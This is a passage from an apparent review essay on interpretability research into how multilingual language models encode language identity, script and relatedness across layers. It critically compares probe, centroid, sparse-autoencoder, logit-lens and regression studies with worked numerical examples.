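| Spanish | 15 | 1 | 83 | 58 | 23 | 99 | 85 | 0 | 32 |
| French | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 100 | 68 |

Martins and Dunn see a preference for Spanish. Most layers from 4 to 14 fit this reading, but at layer 8 most strings are closest to Portuguese. At layer 15 the strings are closest to French, even those that an added sentence had made clearly Spanish or Portuguese. This is probably an artefact, since none of the strings could be French. A likely reason is that the centroids come from parliamentary speeches, which differ from these short strings in length and style as well as language. Differences in length and style can move a vector towards the wrong centroid, so the method is unreliable for texts unlike those that define the centroids.

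A further experiment avoids part of this problem by measuring how the same string's vector moves when its context changes. Martins and Dunn put a short Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each ambiguous string and averaged the vectors of only the string's own tokens. This average moved towards the centroid of the added sentence's language, and it moved much less in the first and last layers than in between. Because the string's tokens were the same each time, the movement must have come from the context. The language information in the middle layers therefore does not come only from the token vectors at layer 0.

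#### A classifier for about 200 languages

Martins and Dunn also trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, using 5,000 sentences for each of about 200 languages and holding out a fifth for testing. Its macro F1, the average of all languages' F1 scores (from 0 to 1), was 0.91 at layer 1, between 0.88 and 0.90 at the layers after it, and 0.88 at layer 16. Spanish became slightly easier to recognise in the middle layers, where its F1 rose from 0.93 at layer 1 to 0.97 at layer 8.

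Some of this success may come from properties other than language. Thai, the only language in the collection written in Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Hindi scored only 0.74 to 0.77 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. The sentences also came from news sites, Wikipedia and religious texts and were not translations of each other, so a classifier could partly rely on subject matter if the sources differed between languages. Bayazit and colleagues similarly note that methods that learn each language's region of the space from examples can confuse language with script, tokenization or domain.

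Lopo and colleagues used parallel sentences, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole result. But Martins and Dunn acknowledge that their study covers only one model, a small one with one billion parameters.

### Why some measurements rise with depth

Several measurements of language identity start low and rise across the layers, either suddenly or steadily. If language identity were weakest in the middle layers, one might expect every measurement to fall there and recover later.

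In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese from the last token of each sentence, at every layer of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy rose from 20% at layer 0, the rate expected from guessing, to 99.8% at layer 1, and it was also 99.8% at the last layer. The average over the layers was 96.2%, which leaves little room for a large drop in the middle layers.

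The jump after the first block doesn't establish their conclusion that this block separates the languages, because it can come entirely from the choice of the last token. That token's vector contains nothing about the other words until the first attention step. Even Chinese, which has its own full stop, scored only 20% at layer 0, so the last token may have been the same special marker in all five languages. A probe on the mean of the token vectors would probably have succeeded at layer 0, since the words usually reveal the language.

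High probe accuracy at every layer is common but not universal. The probes did less well in GPT-OSS-20B, where average accuracy was 93.4% at layer 1 and 88.4% at the last layer, with only 59.2% for Chinese at the last layer.

*CLaS-Bench* describes a steadier rise in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions from one language's average vector to another's become less similar to each other with depth. The Fisher ratio, which compares the separation between languages with the spread within them, peaks in the late layers. Language neurons, feed-forward units active mainly for particular languages, become more common from layer 16 and are concentrated in layers 24 to 28. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds a similar distribution in Llama-3.1 for 21 languages, with modest peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9 and much larger ones later.

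#### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for language identity with sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Kim and colleagues used to edit multilingual-e5-large vectors. The units in these networks are called features, and some are active almost only for one language.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 specific to one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by 9 to 15 languages were most common in the early and middle layers. Martins and Dunn's classifier performed almost equally well at every layer of the same model, so differences between models cannot explain why the number of language-specific features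 rises across the layers while the classifier's performance stays nearly flat.

#### What the different measures count

Probe accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but measures such as the Fisher ratio can keep growing. In the example, raising the offset from 1 to 12 leaves accuracy at 100% but multiplies the squared distance between the centroids by 144. The Fisher ratio uses this squared distance, so it grows by the same factor if the spread within each language stays the same. *CLaS-Bench* and Martins and Dunn could therefore both be right about their respective models, because language identity can be readable in every layer and still account for more of the differences between vectors in the late layers.

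The results also depend on whether a study uses single tokens or whole sentences. *CLaS-Bench* computed its Fisher ratios from tokens. At layer 0, a digit or a comma usually has the same vector in a French text as in an English one. Later layers can add information about the surrounding words, which makes the language of the token easier to identify. A sentence average already combines many words at layer 0, so later layers help less in identifying its language.

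Counts of neurons and features often measure what a block adds to the hidden state instead of what the hidden state contains. Andrylie and colleagues, for example, took their features from the outputs of the feed-forward networks. Because each block adds its output to the hidden state, language information from an earlier layer can remain there without any later block adding it again. The token vectors at layer 0 already provide much of this information, whereas the late blocks have to favour words in the right language. A count of contributions can therefore be low in the early layers and high in the late ones even if a classifier identifies the language equally well at every layer.

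The rules for selecting features can strengthen this pattern. Andrylie and colleagues required a feature to be active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts. Its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. An early feature that responds only to the French word "fleur" would identify French very well but would activate far too rarely to qualify. A late feature that is active whenever the next word should be French would easily qualify.

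Other feature counts vary differently across layers. *LangFIR* reports the most language-specific features in the earliest and latest layers of Llama 3.1 8B and moderate numbers in between, although the late ones activate much more strongly. This pattern fits the three-stage picture better. In Gemma 2 2B, *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* finds mainly shared features in the early layers and both shared and language-specific ones in the middle.

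*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores features of the same model by how strongly they favour one language. At layer 20, the four highest-ranked features for each language scored above a random feature, and other layers gave similar results. This confirms that strongly language-specific features exist at various depths. It is weak evidence of how much language information each layer contains, because the top four of many thousands of features will almost always outscore a random one.

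#### Training and the identity of tokens

The accuracy with which probes identify the language at each layer also changes during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tested BLOOM-560M at several stages of training. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, probes identified the language well at every layer. After step 100,000, their accuracy fell on average and varied more from layer to layer. The paper suggests that the middle layers become more language-neutral as training continues, but the largest drop was in the first layer, so the evidence for this explanation is limited.

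A text's language can remain easy to identify from hidden states even in layers where its exact words are harder to identify. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its hidden state. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Comparing them with language probes is not entirely fair, since choosing one token from a whole vocabulary is much harder than choosing among a few languages. Still, the comparison is consistent with the middle layers keeping broad information about a text's language while losing some detail about its wording.

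### Subtracting each language's centroid

In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) subtracted each language's centroid from the vectors of InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two models that process images as well as text. They used 4,146 image descriptions in English and ten other languages, and averaged the token vectors of each description. They computed the centroids from about half of the descriptions and tested on the other half.

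The table shows average cosine similarities for pairs of the ten non-English languages, in layers 14 to 27 of InternVL3.5 and layers 13 to 24 of Qwen3-VL. The margin is the similarity between translations minus the similarity between unrelated descriptions.

| Model | Translations | Unrelated descriptions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B, original | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, centroids subtracted | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
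| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, centroids subtracted | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The margin grew because the similarity between unrelated descriptions fell almost to zero. The similarity between translations also fell, and it remained well below 1. As in the earlier experiments on multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a constant offset accounts for only part of the difference between languages.

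The larger margin comes only partly from removing language offsets. Subtracting a language's centroid also removes the direction that all the vectors share, which could account for much of the original similarity between unrelated descriptions. Zheng and colleagues do not report the result of subtracting only the overall mean, which would show how much of the change comes from this shared direction.

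Translation retrieval changed less on average, because it already worked well. Before the subtraction, the nearest description in the other language was the correct translation 98.7% of the time in InternVL3.5 and 97.7% in Qwen3-VL. Some languages gained much more. Between English and Hindi, for example, accuracy in InternVL3.5 rose from 88.5% to almost 100%. An offset that barely affects most languages can therefore still make translations harder to match between particular pairs.

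### Removing ten directions

The centroids of eleven languages can differ along at most ten independent directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. Punglia and colleagues used these ten directions to estimate where language identity is located, and tested how much of the difference between translations lies along them.

For a vector $v$ that leads from one version of a problem to its translation, the captured share is

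$$\rho_U(v) = \frac{\|U^\top v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. If a translation moves a vector by 3 within the ten directions and by 4 outside them, the share is $9/(9+16)$, or 36%. If the movement outside grows to 6, the share falls to 20%, although the part within the ten directions is as large as before. A low share in the middle layers therefore does not necessarily mean that the language offsets have become smaller.

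The share fell towards the middle layers and rose again near the output in all four models. Punglia and colleagues estimated the directions from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH collection and measured the share on MGSM, a separate set of 250 grade-school problems. They then removed the ten directions from the MGSM vectors and tested two probes, one trained on the original vectors and the other trained after the removal.

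| Model | Depth of the lowest share | Share captured there | Original probe after removal | New probe after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 29.7% | 35.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 63% | 24.0% | 94.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 51% | 32.8% | 33.7% | 100% |

For R1-Distill, the probe results come from one layer earlier than the captured share. The new probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every layer and in every variation the researchers tried, compared with about 9% for guessing.

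The original probe can fail while the new one succeeds because several directions carry information about language. Suppose French differs from English by 12 on one axis and by 1 on another, and both axes are equally noisy. A probe trained on the full vectors relies mainly on the first axis. Removing that axis ruins its predictions, but a new probe can learn to use the second.

Punglia and colleagues tried a second method, which subtracts the mean over all translations of a problem before finding the main directions of difference. At the MGSM minima, it captured slightly more, between 29.6% and 46.2%. On MATH problems held out from the estimate, increasing the number of directions from 10 to 100 raised its share at layer 18 of Qwen2.5 from 47.9% to 74.0%. A hundred random directions captured only 2.8%.

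Random directions are a weak comparison, however, because a few directions account for much of the variation in these models. Ten high-variance directions chosen without language labels captured 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM-Z1, more than the directions from the language averages did. The captured share therefore does not show that a direction is specific to language.

The new probe's success also depends on using different collections to find the directions and to train and test the probes. The directions came from machine translations of competition problems in MATH, while the probes used professional translations of much easier problems in MGSM. Removing all the differences between the language averages makes those averages identical on the MATH problems. When all group averages are identical, the best-fitting logistic regression can do no better than guessing. The language averages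 in MGSM must therefore differ in some directions that were not found from MATH.

This makes it risky to estimate language directions on one kind of text and assume that removing them erases language identity from another. A fairer test would be to estimate the directions on half of the MGSM problems, then train and test the new probe on the other half. If the probe still succeeded, the change of text collection could not explain its success.

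### What a probe does not show

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about language, but not that the model uses it. In the offset example, a probe finds the difference of 1 whether or not any later block responds to that axis. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) makes this distinction and tests separately whether seven models use the information, by changing their hidden states and checking the language of their output.

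A linear probe can also fail when language information is present, because it can't separate languages that need a curved boundary. Kim and Lee checked for this by using small neural networks as probes. The neural networks performed about as well as the linear probes in five models, but averaged 4.5 points better in GPT-OSS-20B, so the linear probes missed some language information in that model.

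Even when a model does use language identity, the direction a probe finds may be the wrong one for controlling it. *CLaS-Bench* tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language by adding a vector to its hidden states. The benchmark's score combines how often the answers are in that language with how relevant they are to the questions. Across 32 languages, the difference between two languages' average vectors scored 84.5 out of 100, while directions from trained probes scored 48.6 and directions from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another method for separating groups, scored 23.6. The gap was wider for Greek, at 88.4, 9.0 and 6.1.

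A possible reason is that a good classifier gives more weight to directions with little noise, even if the languages differ only slightly along them. Suppose two languages are 12 apart on an axis where sentences have a standard deviation of 6, and 1 apart on an axis where it is 0.1. If the axes vary independently, LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of $12/36 = 0.33$ and $1/0.01 = 100$. The resulting direction lies almost entirely along the second axis. It can be used to identify the language very accurately, but moving a vector along it barely reduces the gap of 12 on the first axis.

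## Separating the effects of family, region, script and amount of data

A language can be identified from every layer, but that does not explain why some languages, such as Danish and Swedish, lie much closer together than others. The t-SNE maps alone could not separate the effects of family, region, script and amount of data. Separating them requires comparing languages that share some of these properties and differ in others, or running an experiment that changes one property and keeps the rest fixed.

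### Overlapping labels in the 31-language sample

Family, region, script and amount of data overlap heavily in the sample of languages that Wilie and colleagues mapped. Of its 18 high-resource languages, 14 are Indo-European and 12 are European, while seven of its eight Southeast Asian languages are low-resource. A map that separated the languages only by resource level would therefore look much like one that separated Europe from Southeast Asia.

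Comparisons between pairs have the same problem. The sample contains 465 pairs, and two high-resource languages are much more likely to share a family or a region than a high-resource and a low-resource language:

| Resource levels | Pairs | Same family | Same region | Same script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 153 | 59% | 44% | 44% |
| One high, one low | 234 | 27% | 17% | 37% |
| Both low | 78 | 27% | 32% | 27% |

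If a shared family raised a pair's similarity score by 0.2 and the amount of data had no effect, high-resource pairs would still score about 0.06 higher on average than mixed pairs, because more of them are related. The stronger neuron correlations between high-resource languages could therefore be partly due to shared family.

One remedy is to compare languages that differ in a single label. The sample has 23 pairs that differ only in script and 18 that differ only in resource level, but none that differ only in family or only in region. A researcher can still compare one pair with another. Urdu, Sinhala and Telugu are all low-resource South Asian languages with different scripts, but only Urdu and Sinhala are related. If Urdu were closer to Sinhala than to Telugu, family would be a plausible reason. However, Telugu is the only Dravidian language in the sample, so any peculiarity of Telugu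 would look like an effect of family.

Even well-matched pairs leave something uncontrolled:

| Pair | Same label | Different label | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian and Ukrainian | Family, region, script | Resource level | They belong to different branches of Slavic, and their alphabets differ in several letters. |
| Indonesian and Javanese | Family, region, script | Resource level | They belong to different branches of Austronesian. |
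| Polish and Ukrainian | Family, region, resource level | Script | They belong to different branches of Slavic. |
| Hindi and Urdu | Family, region | Script, resource level | Two labels change at once, and formal Hindi borrows from Sanskrit where formal Urdu borrows from Persian and Arabic. |

The lists of the ten most strongly correlated pairs in each model allow a few such comparisons. Czech and Russian appear as a pair on the lists for Aya Expanse and the base version of Llama-3.1, although their scripts differ. Serbian, a low-resource language, shares a script with Russian and is about as closely related to it as Czech is, but no pair with Serbian is on any of the six lists. This suggests that the amount of data matters more than the script. Yet Yue Chinese, also a low-resource language, is paired with Chinese on every list. A model can probably apply much of what it has learned from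 Chinese text to Yue, because the two share most of their characters.

The resource labels, which count Swahili as high-resource and Thai as low-resource, are also a poor measure of how much text exists. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics Across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (Chelombitko, Hämäläinen and Komissarov, 2026) reports that, after cleaning, the Serbian Wikipedia has 92 million words and the Danish one 61 million, yet only Serbian is labelled low-resource. The Thai and Telugu editions have more paragraphs than the Hindi one, but of the three languages only Hindi is labelled high-resource. Wikipedia is just one part of a model's training data, so these figures don't show how much text Aya Expanse was trained on, but they make it less certain that a lack of data explains Serbian's absence from the lists.

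### Writing the same language in another script

Changing the script of a text while keeping its language is a more direct test. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, using parallel sentences from an extension of FLORES-200. They transliterated languages such as Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and Korean into Latin letters, once with diacritics and once without. In another experiment, they kept the script and shuffled the words within each sentence. They tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

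Verma and colleagues looked for language neurons, the feed-forward units that are active mainly for particular languages, rather than comparing whole hidden states. If a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 5% each of English and Russian tokens, dividing by the total gives shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares, the quantity from which t-SNE's perplexity is calculated, is 0.64 with natural logarithms. It would be 1.10 if the neuron were equally active in all three languages, so a low entropy marks a selective neuron. The researchers discarded neurons that are rarely active in any language and kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They repeated the selection for each version of the texts and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They also applied a similar procedure to features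 from sparse autoencoders.

| Versions of the texts | Jaccard similarity | Shared neurons if each set had 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Native and romanised, Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.11 | 20 |
| Native and romanised, Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | 40 |
| Original and shuffled | about 0.60 | 75 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between native and romanised neurons was low in the early layers and peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16. The overlap between sparse autoencoder features stayed low at every layer. Romanised texts also shared almost no selected neurons with English, so the model does not just process Hindi in Latin letters as English. Even removing the diacritics from romanised Hindi changed most of the set of selected neurons.

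Shuffling the words made much less difference. The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, including Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and Verma and colleagues do not explain how they divided these texts into words. If they split sentences at spaces, most of the text would have stayed in order, which could explain the high overlap for these three languages.

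They conclude that models organise languages mainly by written form, and that script is the main barrier to a shared representation. If the selected neurons responded to Hindi as a language, the same ones should respond to it in either script, but the two sets differed. The difference remained in the middle layers and in the larger models, so they argue that different input tokens and limited capacity do not fully explain it.

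### From selected neurons to whole hidden states

The experiment shows that the neurons most specific to Hindi in Devanagari are mostly different from those most specific to romanised Hindi. But the hidden states for the two versions could still be close. The selection contains at most about 1,300 of Llama-3.2-1B's roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons for all languages together, and it excludes those that respond to the same meaning in every language. Suppose a sentence in Devanagari and its romanised version each activate 100 neurons equally, and 99 of these are the same. The cosine similarity between the two activation patterns is 0.99, but if the selection keeps only the neuron that differs in each, the Jaccard similarity between the selected sets is 0.

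Whether a neuron is selected for a language also depends on the other languages in the test. A neuron might respond to Hindi equally in both scripts but also to Russian once Russian is in Latin letters. Its entropy would rise and it could drop out of the Hindi set, although its response to Hindi had not changed. Something like this probably happened with English. In a later experiment, Verma and colleagues use a set of English neurons that qualified only in the run with native scripts. Romanising hardly changes English text, so these neurons must have dropped out because of changes in the other languages.

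Another possible explanation is that the models are unfamiliar with romanised text. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which compares each translation with a reference:

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
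| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

For Russian, the scores support their view that the models understand the romanised text but process it with different neurons. The models hardly understand romanised Korean or Japanese, so one would expect different neurons there. The smaller Llama model, which has the lowest overlap, scores only 0.14 on romanised Hindi and 0.07 on romanised Urdu. The larger model has higher overlap and translates better, so familiarity with romanised text may account for part of the effect.

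The shuffling experiment can't separate script from vocabulary, because a shuffled sentence keeps both. It supports the narrower claim that the selected neurons depend little on word order. Relatedness between languages may still matter, because in Verma and colleagues' probes, the neurons selected in both scripts were the best at predicting a language's family, grammar and sound system.

A more direct test would take sentences in Hindi in Devanagari, romanised Hindi, Urdu and English, and find each sentence's nearest neighbours among all of them at every layer. If the closest vector to a romanised Hindi sentence were usually the same sentence in Devanagari, a shared language would outweigh a difference in script at that layer.

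### Slavic and Turkic languages in two scripts

Some language families use more than one script, which allows a similar test with ordinary texts. In 2019, Kudugunta and colleagues compared Slavic and Turkic languages in their translation model because both families include some languages written in Cyrillic and others in Latin letters.

In the token vectors that enter the network, the languages grouped mainly by family but also by script. Towards the top of the encoder, the grouping by script weakened and the grouping by family strengthened. The groups also matched branches within the families. For example, Turkish and Azeri formed one cluster, and Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Kazakh another. Serbian and Croatian were already nearest neighbours at the input and nearly coincided at the top of the encoder.

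This is good evidence that relatedness can outweigh script, but it may not hold for models such as Llama. The translation model was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs with English on one side, so its training directly rewarded translating a Serbian sentence and its Croatian version into the same English sentence. Kudugunta and colleagues also measured similarity with SVCCA, which would not detect a constant offset between the two scripts.

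They also warn that languages with the same script may belong to the same political bloc, which affects the kinds of text available on the web. Similar subject matter could then make these languages look alike even if their scripts had no effect.

### Comparing models with the Indo-European family tree

Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, tested relatedness on a larger scale by building family trees from the hidden states of twelve models. These were mostly older models, including multilingual BERT and XLM-R. For 38 Indo-European languages, they took 7,500 random web sentences per language and proceeded as follows:

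1. They drew a large set of random directions, three for each dimension of the model.
2. They recorded how closely each token's hidden state matched each direction, and averaged the results into a profile for each language.
3. They measured the difference between every two profiles at each layer and averaged it over all layers.
4. They joined the most similar languages first, then the most similar groups, until all 38 formed one tree.

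XLM-R's language tree was compared with a reference tree that linguists had built from related words for 170 concepts. XLM-R's tree kept the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages in separate groups. It also grouped the Slavic languages together, but with the two Baltic languages among them. Its most obvious mistake was to pair Greek with Welsh, which also appeared in two other models' trees.

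The Slavic languages written in Cyrillic formed a separate cluster from those written in Latin letters, so script had a visible effect. But Hindi and Urdu were in the same group despite their different scripts. Persian was next to the languages of northern India, and neither Persian nor Urdu moved towards Arabic, whose script they share. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that relatedness is the main influence and that script modifies its effect.

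This result and that of the romanisation experiment could both hold in the same model, although they seem to contradict each other, because the two studies measure different things. Rakshit and colleagues compare profiles of complete hidden states, while Verma and colleagues compare small sets of neurons chosen because they respond differently to different languages. Hindi and Urdu might be close in most directions and still have separate sets of highly language-specific neurons.

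The trees are weaker evidence about the middle layers because they average over layers, giving the first and last ones, where individual tokens matter most, the same weight as the middle ones. In two Pythia models, which learn mainly from English, the agreement with the reference tree also began to emerge by step 100, when a model can have learned very little grammar. Shared words and tokens are a more likely source of the agreement than grammar at that stage. Region could also explain the position of Persian and the closeness of Hindi and Urdu.

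### The simplex of Germanic and Romance languages

In the ICML workshop paper *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of script by using only languages written in the Latin alphabet. They compared English, German, Dutch and Swedish with French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The eight languages form 28 pairs.

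For each pair, the researchers collected translated words that the tokenizer keeps whole. Every such word has an output vector, the part of the unembedding matrix that gives the word its score. Averaging the differences between the output vectors of translations gives a direction from one language to the other. To compare two directions, $x$ and $y$, they used the product

$$\langle x, y \rangle = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$$

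where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all tokens. This reduces the influence of directions in which the whole vocabulary varies strongly.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve similar languages. Within each family, the languages formed a shape close to a simplex (a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four). The simplex was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family as a whole. Marinov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent languages hierarchically, with family membership separate from the differences between languages within a family.

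However, almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron. The right angle can also arise without a hierarchy. For example, if three unrelated languages have the vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), their average is (1, 1, 1) and the difference between the first two is (3, −3, 0). The dot product of the average and the difference is 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, so they are perpendicular. The same happens whenever the vectors are equally long and have equal angles between them. If a family's direction is close to the average of its languages, the simplex is therefore weak evidence that the model represents families. Repeating the analysis with a mixed group, such as English, Spanish, Swedish and Italian, would show whether real families give a different result.

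The distances within the simplex are more informative, because linguistically closer languages lay closer together. French and Spanish texts from Wikipedia also separated along the direction from Italian to Portuguese, which suggests that some of the same features distinguish different pairs of Romance languages. Script can't explain these patterns, but spelling might. For example, German directions were associated with capital letters because German capitalises all nouns. The simplex is a property of the output vectors, so it may not exist in the hidden states of the middle layers.

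### Shared words and tokens

Related languages have many similar words, which a tokenizer often splits into the same tokens. These shared tokens could place related languages close together even without any deeper similarity. Chelombitko and colleagues trained a separate tokenizer for each of 49 languages in Latin script and computed the distance between vocabularies as 1 minus their Jaccard similarity. The average distance was 0.67 within families and 0.82 between them, so related languages shared more of their tokens on average.

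The correlation between vocabulary distance and distance in the family tree was 0.33. It was significant in a Mantel test, which checks whether a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the languages in one table of distances many times and recomputing the correlation each time. But it accounts for only about 11% of the variation, so vocabulary and relatedness are far from interchangeable.

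English is a Germanic language, but it has borrowed much of its vocabulary from French and Latin. Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that this borrowing raises the average distance among the Germanic languages, which is 0.71, compared with 0.51 among the Romance languages. In the lists by Wilie and colleagues, English correlates more strongly with French than with German in all six models, and none of the lists includes the pair of English and Dutch. Descent alone would predict a stronger correlation with German than with French. Borrowed vocabulary could explain the difference, although the large amount of French text may also contribute.

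Whether a study should control for shared tokens depends on its question. Related languages share words and therefore tokens, which makes their vectors more similar. A study that estimates the total effect of relatedness should not control for shared tokens, because they are part of that effect. A study that tests whether similar grammar also makes the vectors more similar has to compare languages with equal token overlap. Rakshit and colleagues take the first approach and treat tokenization as a property of the model, so their trees do not show how much similarity would remain without shared tokens.

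When Wu and colleagues removed all shared tokens in experiments with small two-language models, transfer from English to other languages hardly fell. This suggests that much of the similarity between languages would remain without shared tokens. But the experiments did not test whether related languages stay closer to each other than unrelated ones. Script can also have an effect through token counts, even if two languages share no tokens.

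### A regression or a crossed sample

A regression can estimate several effects at once. The closest example is *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026), a study of 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, which form 3,240 pairs. Wang and colleagues took word vectors from the last layer of multilingual BERT and XLM-R-large. For each language, they ranked all pairs of concepts by similarity, and then measured how far the rankings of two languages differed. They modelled this difference, $d_{ij}$, for languages $i$ and $j$ roughly as

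$$d_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_1\, \text{geographic}_{ij} + \beta_2\, \text{genealogical}_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_i + u_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

with separate coefficients for four groups of concepts. The terms $u_i$ and $u_j$ allow for languages that differ from all others more or less than average.

More distantly related languages differed more in every group of concepts and in both models, even after the researchers accounted for geography. An increase of one standard deviation in genealogical distance raised $d$ by 0.016 to 0.026, which is small compared with the average $d$ of about 0.9. Geography was a less reliable predictor, with a consistent effect only for social and cultural concepts, where it was about 0.01.

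Wang and colleagues did not include script or token overlap, though, and their genealogical distance is based on similarities between word forms, so it partly measures shared spelling. For example, English, Dutch and Swedish all have the word "hand", and a model given that word alone, without a language marker, must produce the same vector for all three languages. They also subtracted each language's average vector, so their results don't measure language offsets.

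A study of the middle layers could run the same kind of regression on parallel sentences, fitting it separately at each layer and adding terms for whether each pair of languages shares a script and how many tokens the pair shares. It could measure both neuron correlations and distances between centroids, since a property such as script may affect only one of them.

The amount of training data needs separate treatment because it is a property of each language, not of a pair. The terms $u_i$ and $u_j$ absorb its general effect, along with translation quality and anything else specific to each language. A researcher could then check whether languages with more training text have lower values of $u$. In the 31-language sample, this check would have 31 observations, one per language, even though there are 465 pairs.

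A regression cannot separate properties that always occur together, so the choice of languages matters more than their number. A crossed sample includes every combination of two properties:

| Family branch | Latin script | Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|
| Slavic | Polish, Croatian | Ukrainian, Serbian |
| Turkic | Turkish, Azerbaijani | Kazakh, Kyrgyz |

If Croatian were closer to Serbian than to Turkish, and Kazakh closer to Turkish than to Ukrainian, relatedness would outweigh script in both families. FLORES-200 also contains Banjar and Minangkabau in both Arabic and Latin script. Researchers can therefore compare scripts within a single language without automatic transliteration, although models have probably learned from very little text in either language.

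None of these studies varies the amount of data while keeping the languages the same. Researchers could do this by training several small models on text that differs only in the amount of one language, such as Javanese. If Javanese moved towards Indonesian and English as its share grew, the cause would have to be the additional text, because its family, region and script would be the same in every model.

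## Testing what the shared middle layers do

A language model might place translations close together in its middle layers without using that closeness. A sentence and its translation contain the same names and numbers, which could give them similar vectors even if the later blocks responded to something else. Plots, neighbour counts and probes only describe hidden states, so they can't show whether the model depends on the arrangement. To find out, researchers have to change something, such as a hidden state, a group of neurons or the training data, and see what happens to the output.

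These tests also need a control. Almost any large change to a hidden state makes a model's answers worse, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what the changed part does unless a comparable change elsewhere lowers accuracy less.

### The logit lens

Much of the debate concerns whether the shared region is neutral or leans towards English. Most of the evidence for English comes from the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Wendler and colleagues used it when they found the English word "flower" in Llama-2's hidden states before the Chinese word overtook it. The lens treats a hidden state from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one:

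$$P_j(t) = \text{softmax}\left(U\,\text{norm}(h^{(j)})\right)_t$$

Here $U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and $P_j(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at layer $j$.

The lens's main weakness is that training fits $U$ only to the final layer's vectors. Earlier layers may arrange information differently, but the lens still returns a word for them. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which the lens failed on several models, including BLOOM, and often returned just the input token.

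Even when the lens produces a sensible word, that word can be misleading. Suppose that the first dimension of a hidden state stands for the idea of a flower and the second for French. The output vector of "flower" is (3, 0) and that of "fleur" is (2, 2). A hidden state of (2, 0) contains the idea but no French. Its scores are 6 for "flower" and 4 for "fleur", so if these were the only two words, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 88%. Changing the state to (2, 2) gives scores of 6 and 8, and "fleur" now gets 88%. English is the default in this model when the hidden state doesn't indicate another language, so the lens would report English in the middle layers even though the hidden state has no English component.

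The bias towards English that Bayazit and colleagues found when they read words out of hidden states also depends on the lens. Before reading out words, the tuned lens applies a learned transformation that predicts the final hidden state from the earlier one. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the ordinary lens assigned much more probability to English in the second half of the layers than the tuned lens or the comparison with each language's cloud of vectors did. The tuned lens and the cloud comparison both favoured the language of the question.

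These two methods are also biased. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final state, so it may show the output language too early. The clouds are built from the vectors of texts in each language, which favours the language of the input. The comparison shows that English words under the ordinary lens are weak evidence on their own, but it cannot show which method is right, because nobody knows the true "internal language" of a hidden state, if it has one.

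### The semantic hub hypothesis

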